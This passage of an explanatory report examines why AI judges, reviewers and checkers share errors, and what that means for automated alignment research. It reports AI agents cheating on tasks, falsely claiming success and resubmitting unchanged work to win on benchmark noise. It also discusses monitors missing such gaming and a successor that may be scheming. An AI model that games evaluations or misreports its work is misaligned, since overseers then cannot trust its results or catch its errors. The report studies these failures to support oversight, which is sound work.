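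Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the language tests, which implies error correlations between 0.08 and 0.16. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten answers per item at random from the pooled human answers, treating the annotators as interchangeable. The comparison with models favours people, because the majority answer of the same annotators is taken as correct. If most of them made the same mistake, it would count as correct, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

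That definition of truth may inflate the models' correlation on the language tests, where some disputed items have no clear answer. It can't explain the whole result, because the correlation was higher on RewardBench, which does not rely on those annotators' majority. None of these tests involves a plan or a forecast of its outcome, so 2.18 is not an estimate for nine judges of flood schemes.

### A panel that beat its members

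Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, found a similar correlation but a better result. Their judges decided whether the text of an online product listing supported a stated detail, such as the colour silver, contradicted it or left it open. Seven models each judged 12,726 listings with three prompts, giving 21 judges.

The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family, which here means one model with different prompts, and 0.34 between different models. By the formula, one model with three prompts is worth about 1.5 votes and three different models about 1.8. Accuracy followed the same order:

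| Panel | Judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, on average | 1 | 88.0% |
| Best single judge | 1 | 92.1% |
| One model, three prompts, on average | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt, on average | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

The full panel beat its best member by about three points, which shows that a panel worth fewer than three independent votes can still be useful. The average correlation between judges doesn't determine whether a panel will beat its best judge. A majority vote fails only when enough judges make the same mistake on the same item, and two panels with the same average correlation can differ in how often that happens.

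The panel's lead is probably smaller than three points, however, because most of the reference labels depend on the panel. The program that generated the listings also labeled each one. When the panel's majority matched that label, as it did in 88.9% of cases, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label without review. In those cases the panel was right by definition, and any judge that disagreed with it was marked wrong.

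An expert checked this by auditing 400 accepted labels and overturned 12. At that rate, the panel's true accuracy would be about two points lower. The best judge's accuracy would change too, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how it answered when the panel was wrong.

Unanimous verdicts were also more reliable here than in Kohli's tests. The expert overturned none of the 100 in the audit. One likely reason is that the listing contained the evidence, so a judge could find the answer by reading carefully. A flood plan doesn't contain evidence of what its pumps will cost to maintain, so every judge has to rely on its prior assumptions.

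### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical software safer, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then choosing the output by a vote across the versions. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical missile-defence system from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than expected if they failed independently. Some of the programmers had made equivalent logical errors without any contact with each other.

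Judges' errors can be correlated because some plans are harder than others, even if the judges have nothing else in common. Suppose every judge gets the easy half of plans right and errs on 40% of the hard half, independently of the other judges. Each judge then errs on 20% of all plans. If errors were independent across all plans, two judges would both err on 4% of them, but they actually both err on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%, which gives an error correlation of 0.25.

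Kohli tested whether difficulty explains the correlation between judges' errors by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent. This kept the effect of difficulty for people and removed any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of the correlation. Difficulty for models could explain more, since models may be confused by different items from the ones people disagree on.

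Shared data is another likely cause. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of text, and sometimes on the output of other models. If most published descriptions of pump schemes leave out upkeep, models from every company may underestimate what pumps cost. The evidence is indirect, because neither the leaderboard comparison nor the judge-panel studies varied the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues did find that combining reward models helped more when the models had differed from the start of pretraining, which is consistent with this explanation.

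Models may also share ways of reading a question or reasoning about it. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items. About half of their answers on these items were "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5% of items in the full test. The judges seem to have applied a looser standard for contradiction than the annotators did. When Kohli told the judges to reason step by step, their error correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Changing the wording slightly or making the answers more random had almost no effect on the correlation.

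A council could measure the correlation in errors for its own kind of decision by giving several models old plans with known outcomes and recording which flaws each one missed. Kohli's estimates of the effective number of votes stabilized at about 200 items. Few towns have built that many flood schemes, so the council would have to pool records with other towns.

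## Which kinds of separation catch more errors?

Separating a reviewer from a proposer can take as little as a new instruction in the prompt or as much as a year of measurements. Which kind of separation helps depends on why the two would fail together. The table lists the kinds from the smallest change to the largest, with the effects that experiments so far suggest. In the table, "leniency" covers both self-preference and the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. The last column assumes that the reviewer makes a new estimate of the chosen option.

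| What changes | Shared ignorance | Leniency towards own work | Optimizer's curse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role in the prompt | Stays | Stays if the conversation continues | Hardly changes |
| The session | Stays | Mostly goes | Loses the part of the error that varies between attempts |
| What the reviewer sees | Stays | Loses the pull of the earlier verdict | Shrinks if the old estimate is hidden |
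| The model | Shrinks where the models know different things | Mostly goes, but some favour for related models remains | Loses the part of the error that the models don't share |
| The evidence | Goes, for whatever the evidence covers | Goes | Goes, if the evidence played no part in the choice |

None of these changes adds an option that the proposer left out, unless the reviewer may propose options too.

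### The same model in a new role

Many systems turn one model into a panel by giving each copy a different role. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested such a panel on judging whether a text supports a claim. One copy of GPT-5.5 Chat, the sceptic, looked for contradictions and gaps. Another, the advocate, accepted paraphrase and direct inference as support. A third, the domain expert, checked names, quantities and coverage. The copies argued for two rounds, and a fixed rule, usually a majority vote, determined the verdict.

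The error correlation between two roles ranged from 0.29 to 0.98 across six datasets. The 0.98 comes from a dataset on which the panel recognised only 3.8% of the supported claims, so the roles failed together on nearly half of the items. On two harder datasets, the sceptic's errors differed from the advocate's. But the advocate's and the domain expert's errors had correlations between 0.67 and 0.93 on every dataset, and together they could outvote the sceptic.

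Ji tried seven rewritten sets of prompts to see whether better instructions would separate the roles. Of 120 test items, 49 stayed wrong under the original prompts and all seven alternatives. The best rewrite fixed seven items, all of which the panel had previously declined to answer. The new wording had made the panel more likely to answer but gave it no new information.

*Social Chain of Thought* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system modelled on medical diagnosis, measured the effect of roles more directly. The errors of two copies of Qwen-2.5-32B had a correlation of 0.690 when the copies had the same role and 0.648 when they had different roles. By the formula for the effective number of votes, giving the copies different roles raises the pair from 1.18 effective votes to 1.21.

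### The same model in a new session

In fresh-context review, the same model reviews the work in a session without the original conversation. This removes most of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found in ratings, but it is less clear whether it also helps the model find more errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. It scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

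Reviews in a new session had an F1 of 28.6%, significantly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But they were not significantly different from a single review in the original session, which scored 27.1%. Song had claimed an advantage over the single review in the first version of the paper, but withdrew the claim after averaging all the runs and excluding one with unverifiable records.

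*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reuses these reviews and prints the prompts. The prompt for the second review in the original session instructed the model to concentrate on parts it had not criticised before, which may explain some of that review's low score.

The model also seems to find much the same errors in a new session as in the original one. A review in a new session and one in the original session had an overlap of 59.9%, measured as the number of errors found in both reviews divided by the number found in either. That is no lower than the overlap between two reviews in new sessions, which was 52.2%.

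### Hiding the conclusion and hiding the goal

Designers can also limit what a reviewer sees. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built a procedure called a Tribunal, which hides the proposer's conclusion:

1. Two proposers read a claim and a fixed set of passages, and put forward quotations that support or contradict the claim.
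2. A program checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor, which is also a language model, judges what each quotation establishes. It does not see who proposed the quotation or for which side.
4. The program admits a quotation only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's. It derives a verdict from the admitted quotations, or gives none if there are none.

Hiding the conclusion keeps the auditor from simply following it, but the auditor can still make the same errors. In an earlier trial, Pavlíček and colleagues used one small model in every role and let it search for evidence. The Tribunal got 22 of its 50 verdicts wrong, and a single judge built on the same model was wrong on all 22 of those claims.

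In the main study, the Tribunal's separation of roles improved the small model's accuracy no more than asking a single judge repeatedly. With 300 claims and fixed evidence, the model was right on 186 claims as a single judge. Letting the Tribunal overrule the judge whenever it reached a verdict raised this to 195. Asking the judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority answer gave 196 with a similar amount of computation.

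Another kind of separation is to hide the goal from the reviewer. Song compared reviewers who saw only the work with reviewers who also saw the request behind it. Without the request, F1 rose from 24.0% to 27.0% for the weakest outside model and from 26.8% to 29.0% for a stronger one, and hardly changed for the strongest. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the largest shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.9 if failed sessions count as zero.

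However, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a reviewer without a specification can compare code only with itself, so it cannot notice a requirement that the code ignores. Less context does not always help, either. On one dataset, accuracy was 78.8% when Ji hid the earlier rounds of debate from the panel and 83.6% when the panel had the full history. The council would probably do best to hide the adviser's recommendation from the reviewer but show the reviewer everything the town has asked for.

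### A different model

A model that differs from the proposer only in its final training is not very independent of it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained from the same base model by the same method, with only the random seed changed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, above the average of 0.24 between different models in the same test.

Song's second study is the most direct test of cross-model review. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces of work and planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed them under two, with and without the original request. Each model reviewed each piece three times per condition, for a total of 900 sessions.

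A single review by another model was not clearly better than one by the original model in a new session. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3%, against 28.6% for the original model, but the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, lower than the original model did when it reviewed its work in the session that produced it.

The result was clearer with two reviews. One same-model review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two same-model reviews in new sessions found 64 (42.7%). The difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

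But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces of work without a failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. The gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from the author. The GPT-5.4 review in the mixed pair found 64 errors, while the three same-model runs found 56, 37 and 29, so at least one review in the same-model pair was much weaker than the review that replaced it.

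Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. The same-model review alone missed 94 and the GPT-5.4 review alone missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. By the formula for two checks that miss the same flaw, the reviews' error correlation was about 0.31. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 points, to 58.0%.

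The evidence behind these figures is weak. They come from a single-author preprint, and no journal or conference has reviewed the earlier reports it builds on. For the same-model reviews, Song has only files transcribed by the session that ran the reviews, with no raw output to check them against. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files.

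The language of the reviews may also have favoured the mixed pair. A program credited findings partly by matching their keywords against a Korean answer key, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the first run were in English. Song also reran the comparison on public data from another benchmark, where the mixed pair found 0.5 points more, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. That test differed in too many ways to count as a failed replication.

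A different model also makes mistakes of its own. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, mostly complaints that a real tool or feature did not exist. The author's model did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on code (F1 of 40.7% against 37.2%) and much worse on documents (24.5% against 42.1%), although Song did not test these differences either.

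### Checking across model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, covering 37 open models and nine sets of problems, from logic puzzles to factual questions. Models solved the problems, and a checker model accepted or rejected each answer. The study compared checkers judging their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families.

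They measured the benefit as the gain from asking the solver again until the checker accepts an answer:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the checker accepts 80% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 answers it accepts 54 correct and 32 wrong, and accuracy among accepted answers rises only to 63%. If it accepts 40% of the wrong ones, that accuracy rises to 77%.

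The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger within a family and largest across families. Stronger models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family than weaker models did, but slightly fewer from other families. Even across families, checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Lu and colleagues' results therefore favour a judge that solves problems differently from the proposer, and choosing a model from a different company does not guarantee that difference.

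Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that when a strong model checks itself, the solver is also strong and makes few errors. A solver that is right 90% of the time can improve by at most ten percentage points, and its remaining errors come from the problems it finds hardest. Lu and colleagues add that the newer reasoning models had often checked their answers before giving them, which left fewer errors for another round of self-checking to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

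Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where testing an answer is easier than finding one, as in Countdown. It helped less with factual questions, where a checker needs the same knowledge as the solver.

Pavlíček and colleagues found no such benefit from using a model from a different family. The Tribunal's verdicts were correct 79% of the time with one Qwen model in every role, and 77% of the time with an auditor from Google's Gemma family. The Gemma auditor also didn't make the verdicts more independent of those from a Qwen judge working alone, possibly because every role received the same passages, so a misleading passage could cause errors in all of them.

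The choice of auditor affected outcomes more than the choice of proposers. Switching between a larger and a smaller Qwen model as auditor changed whether the outcome was right on 19–20% of claims, while the same switch among the proposers did so on 8–10%. A developer with one different model available would therefore affect the outcome more by making it the auditor, though neither switch clearly improved accuracy in this study.

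Results with recent commercial models are mixed too. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 favoured failed work by a Claude agent and GPT-6 Sol favoured failed work by GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini was harsher on GPT-4o. The comparison included only two agents, so it can't separate a judge's bias towards its own model family from the effect of differences in the agents' ability.

### What survives repeated checks

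If one check misses some errors, the council could require every plan to pass five checks. Suppose half of all plans are right, and each check accepts every right plan and 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the wrong plans would pass all five. Of the plans that passed, 99.8% would be right.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, shows that related checks catch fewer errors than independent ones would, because the errors that pass one check are the ones most likely to pass the next. For example, 100 wrong answers might include 50 with obvious errors and 50 with subtle ones. If each check accepts 10% of the obvious errors and 50% of the subtle ones, the first accepts 30 wrong answers, 5 with obvious errors and 25 with subtle ones. The second accepts 13 of those 30, or 43%, because most of the errors that reach it are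 subtle.

In general, let α be the probability that a check accepts a particular wrong answer, and let the checks be independent once α is fixed. The share of wrong answers that pass k checks, m(k), is then the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers. If a share p of all answers is right and right answers always pass, then

share of passed answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) · m(k))

When α is 0.3 for every wrong answer, m(k) is 0.3ᵏ, as with independent checks. In Han's example, α still averages 0.3 but varies between wrong answers, so that two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Han models this variation with a beta distribution, under which a check accepts (0.7 + j) / (2.33 + j) of the errors that have already passed j checks.

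| Number of checks | Surviving errors that pass the last check | Passed answers that are right, if checks are independent | Passed answers that are right, with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The two predictions are equal after one check, so a single check can't reveal the problem. After five checks, 4.7% of the passed answers are wrong, about twenty times the share expected if the checks were independent.

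In this example more checks always help, if slowly. There is a ceiling, however, if some errors pass every check. Let c be the share of wrong answers that no check ever catches. With enough checks, every other wrong answer fails at least once, so m(k) falls towards c and no further. The best possible result is

p / (p + (1 − p) · c)

If half of 1,000 answers are right and c is 10%, 50 of the 500 wrong answers will pass however many checks are added. Even if all 500 right answers also pass, only 500 of the 550 passed answers, or 90.9%, are right. If every check relies on the town's adviser, plans that use the adviser's upkeep figure are among those 50.

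Real checks also reject some right answers, so adding too many checks can make the results less accurate. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of passed answers that are right peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty. In this example, right answers that nearly always pass are rarer than wrong answers that do, so a long series of checks removes right answers faster.

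Han tested the theory only on simulated data, where it recovered the correlations built into the simulation. The theory also treats the checks as interchangeable, an assumption that fits repeated checks by one model better than checks by different models. A developer could estimate the correlation by having a checker judge each of the proposer's known errors twice. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. With five verdicts per error, Han could hardly tell errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, though the difference was visible with fifty.

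### Evidence from outside the models

Outside evidence can catch errors that no model would. The classic demonstrations come from planning, where a program can check step by step whether a plan reaches its goal. Such a checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a plan that fails. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans and then criticise them. The system did worse when GPT-4 checked the plans than when a sound checker did, largely because GPT-4 approved plans that did not work.

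*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) extended this to three reasoning and planning tasks. Models that criticised and revised their own answers often did worse than if they had kept their first guess. A sound checker improved the results, and much of the improvement was possible without criticism, by having the model guess many times and the checker pick out a guess that worked. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed a general design on this principle, in which language models suggest plans and outside critics vet them.

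The models in these studies are now old, and Tsui's results suggest that reasoning models correct many more of their own errors. The case for using a sound checker has dated less, because the checker's verdict doesn't depend on the model's own judgment.

Few checkers in current use are sound. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checkers used in training, reports that language models tend to accept too much when used as checkers. On one set of maths problems, a model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

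Checkers that follow fixed rules have different faults. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested several of them on correct answers written in equivalent forms. Two rejected 19.1% and 25.4% of the correct answers in a category for fractions. Another allowed an error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 where the answer was 10,000. These faults are easier to find than a model's, because anyone can read the rules.

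Outside evidence also removes only the errors it covers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that using a different model as the reviewer makes its errors less like the author's, but that the reviewer can check the work against what people wanted only if the specification comes from outside. This claim rests on argument rather than experiment, and it assumes that the specification is free of the shared error. If the town's adviser also wrote the requirements, they might allow 50,000 a year for upkeep, and even a perfect check against them would approve the pumps.

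For the council, maintenance records from a neighbouring town would correct the upkeep figure whichever model read them. They would not show that the list of options lacks the upstream scheme, or how much the residents value the farmland. No program can certify that a flood plan will work for thirty years, the way a program can certify a plan for stacking blocks.

### How disagreement reveals an error, and when it can't

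The easiest way to notice a shared error is to look for disagreement between parties that worked separately. *Checking the Checkers* reports that most answers on which checkers disagreed were incorrect, so a split vote is a good reason to look again. The four judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* split two against two on 27% of the conversations they assessed. In that study, counting ties as approvals exaggerated the difference between two agents on retail tasks by 8.3 points, while counting them as rejections left an error of 0.5 points.

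Grouping the judges by their past errors can reveal more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* sorted judges into groups whose errors were correlated and removed one group at a time. On one dataset, this changed the majority verdict on 214 of the 523 items that the full panel had got wrong. A verdict that depends on one group is therefore suspect. But on the other 309 items, the majority stayed wrong whichever group was removed. The test included only items the panel had got wrong, so it does not show how often removing a group would change a correct verdict.

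Disagreement cannot reveal an error that every party endorses, as Afrin and Shihab proved for panels of judges. In Song's mixed pair, both reviews flagged 35 errors and one or the other alone flagged 50 more, but nothing in either review pointed to the 65 that both missed. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can spot invented citations, found 30 that two models both accepted, and suggests looking up such entries in an outside database.

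Using the overlap between two reviews to estimate how many errors remain can create false confidence. Song planted 150 errors, and 65 remained after the same-model review and the GPT-5.4 review. Someone who didn't know the total might estimate that only 17 remained. The same-model review found 35 of the 64 errors that GPT-5.4 found, which suggests that it catches about 55% of errors. It found 56 in all, so the estimated total would be about 102, and the two reviews found 85 of them between them. This method is valid for independent reviews, but here the errors that one review found were easier for the other to find too.

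### Planted errors and withheld evidence

Planting errors solves part of this problem, because whoever plants them knows how many there are and can measure how often each reviewer misses an error and how often all of them miss the same one. It also shows which kinds of errors reviewers tend to miss. In Song's study, same-model reviews in a new session found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the errors about how the work would be used in practice. GPT-5.4 found 58% and 26%, respectively.

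However, whoever plants an error has to know that it is one. A council that wrongly believes pumps cost 50,000 a year to maintain will not plant that figure as a mistake. The problem is worse when a model writes the test. In Song's study, the same model wrote the work and planted the errors, so the test could hardly include a mistake that the model would not recognise. Han recommends measuring the correlation between checks on the proposer's real errors, which a checker may miss more often than errors from elsewhere.

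Another test removes evidence instead of adding errors. Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the passages that settled each claim with passages written for other claims. The right response was then usually to give no verdict, but judges and Tribunals still gave one on 7% to 14% of the claims. The council could withhold the pump maker's data and see whether the adviser still states an upkeep cost with confidence. If it does, the figure comes from the adviser's general beliefs, not the documents. The figure might still be correct, since a model can learn the answer in training. The test therefore finds unsupported claims but doesn't show which of them are false.

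### Forecasts scored against outcomes

If the proposer, forecaster, judge and council all accept an error, only an outcome that none of them expected will reveal it. For example, if the town installs one pump and the upkeep bill is far above the forecast, the forecast was wrong even though they all agreed on it. Catching errors this way requires the adviser to state numerical forecasts in advance, so that someone can later compare them with what happened.

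The council often learns how a scheme turned out only after it can no longer change its decision. It can ask the adviser for forecasts that can be checked sooner, such as the first year's upkeep or the time needed to get a permit. It can also ask for forecasts of how old schemes turned out, though the model's training data may include those results. A good record on short-term costs is little evidence of how well the adviser can forecast the effects of a rare flood, and any flood defence would look reliable after ten dry years.

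The council also sees outcomes only for the plans it carries out. If it builds pumps, it learns their true cost but not what the upstream scheme would have saved, so a mistaken reason for leaving that scheme off the list can go uncorrected for decades.

Scoring only the chosen plans is also misleading because of the optimizer's curse. Even if an adviser's forecasts were right on average, the council would see the chosen plans fall short of their forecasts and conclude that the adviser was biased, when the whole shortfall came from choosing the plans with the highest forecasts. To distinguish this effect from shared ignorance, the council needs to score forecasts that played no part in the choice, such as next year's river levels or the upkeep of pumps that other towns have already built.

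## What happens when AI carries research from idea to verdict?

Outside evidence can correct an error that every model shares, but AI agents increasingly produce that evidence too. A research agent proposes a hypothesis, predicts what an experiment should show if it is true, runs the experiment and judges what the results establish. Automated research is therefore the most complete current example of one AI system filling every role. Some AI developers want to use such agents for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents' findings would then be used to help decide whether the next AI system is safe to use.

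### Adding up studies that share a flaw

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps human researchers estimate the probability that its successor is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the successor starts work, which includes helping to assess the next agent. A mistake in one assessment can therefore affect all the later ones.

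The argument starts with what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Interpreting a safety test is one example. Researchers can't put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to measure substitutes, such as its honesty in staged conversations, and then judge how much these reveal. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and later experiments showed that they were wrong. With a mistaken safety assessment, researchers might discover the error only after the system is in use.

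Training then leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least able to catch. If developers reward agents for research that people approve of, the agents learn to avoid only the errors that people notice, as in the flood plan whose remaining flaws all involved pumps. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect from a person. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can also write papers faster than people can review them carefully.

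Even if every paper states its uncertainty correctly, combining their evidence can lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how language models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten can fail together. Papers can also share errors because the same model wrote them, the human reviewers have the same biases or the experiments use the same methods.

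A smaller example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system is safe, and five studies test it. Every study passes a safe system, but a flaw leads each study to pass an unsafe one 25% of the time. After one favourable study, the probability that the system is safe is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80%

If the flaws are independent, an unsafe system passes all five studies only 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, of the time. Five favourable studies then raise the probability that the system is safe to 99.9%. But if all five rest on one assumption, which has a 25% chance of misleading them, an unsafe system that passes the first study also passes the other four, so the probability stays at 80%.

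| Flaws in the studies | Chance that the system is unsafe after one favourable study | Chance after five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0.1% |
| Partly shared | 20% | 4.8% |
| Fully shared | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, a shared flaw would mislead all five studies 5% of the time, and separate flaws account for the rest of each study's 25%. Treating these studies as independent understates the risk by a factor of almost fifty. As with repeated checks of one plan, a single study can't reveal the problem, because its 80% confidence is correct in all three cases.

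Comparing the studies in pairs may not reveal the problem, since Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can be linked even when no two are correlated. Suppose study A is flawed if one coin lands heads, study B if a second coin lands heads, and study C if the two coins match. No two studies have correlated errors, but all three are flawed a quarter of the time, twice as often as if their flaws were independent.

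Bowkis and colleagues deliberately set sabotage aside, and their argument doesn't need a deceptive system because the errors they describe come from training, flawed supervision and shared assumptions. They don't test the argument experimentally, but they cite some warning signs from tests with impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. They add that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research, but they don't measure the correlation in either.

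The severity of the problem depends partly on how many findings an assessment has to combine. If one experiment were decisive, there would be nothing to combine. An agent could also select a few key papers for people to study closely, but those people would have to trust its selection.

### When benchmarks decide what works

Some alignment research has clearer measures of success. In a study at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known failures in small models. One was sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Benchmarks, sets of test tasks that the researchers had fixed in advance, decided whether a correction worked. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

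1. The agent reads a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, and proposes a training method.
2. It describes the method in a short paper before it sees any results.
3. A separate monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, checks the code for forbidden shortcuts such as training on benchmark data.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate evaluator scores the model on three to five benchmarks and posts the result to a leaderboard.

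The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closes. Raising a benchmark result from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, closes a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

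For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also reduced the failures in almost every comparison using Petri, an auditing tool that stages longer conversations. Chen and colleagues did not use those audits to choose the methods, so the optimizer's curse does not inflate the audit results.

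The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of search on average. But the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and revise it. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' score upwards and do not treat the comparison as direct. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

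Some agents tried to exploit that noise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case, so the count may miss kinds of cheating that this model does not detect.

The benchmarks could not show whether the methods caused harm that nobody had thought to test for. Chen and colleagues checked general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training. Some benchmarks also use a language model to grade the answers, so their results are not entirely independent evidence. The first version of the study, which Anthropic posted in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate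 Alignment Failures*, said that an objective benchmark decided whether a fix worked. The later version refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance.

These results show that agents can make progress on safety problems people already know how to measure. They do not refute Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument is about problems people can't measure well. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction and warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research.

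### Many attempts, one idea

The agents tried hundreds of methods, but many were variations on the same idea. Of the methods proposed against sycophancy, 98% trained the small model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself, an approach that builds on a technique published in 2023. Of those proposed against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

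This is correlation in proposals, where if one attempt overlooks a good option, the others tend to overlook it too. Suppose a single attempt misses the best option 60% of the time. Five independent attempts would all miss it only 8% of the time, but five attempts that always produce the same list would all miss it 60% of the time. If the council asked five copies of its adviser for flood schemes, all five lists might be full of pumps and omit the upstream scheme.

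Correlated proposals also make the evidence harder to combine. If nearly every method for reducing sycophancy relies on one technique, a hidden weakness in that technique could undermine nearly all of them, and success with many variations would not reveal it.

The agents in this study could read each other's results, so they may have converged partly by copying. But for two other failures, they switched techniques when an alternative scored better. To see what the agents were overlooking, Chen and colleagues ran two more that could use a method only if a language model rated it novel enough. The resulting methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method did worse on sycophancy but much better on power seeking, so the usual search had missed at least one good option.

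Runs that share no results can converge as well. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran a system called Agent Laboratory 1,000 times on the same task and asked it to choose four of 20 datasets for its experiments. It made a choice in 945 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Random choice would do this about once in 4,845 runs. The researchers shuffled the list each time, so the chosen datasets varied. With a fixed list, most runs would have used the same four datasets.

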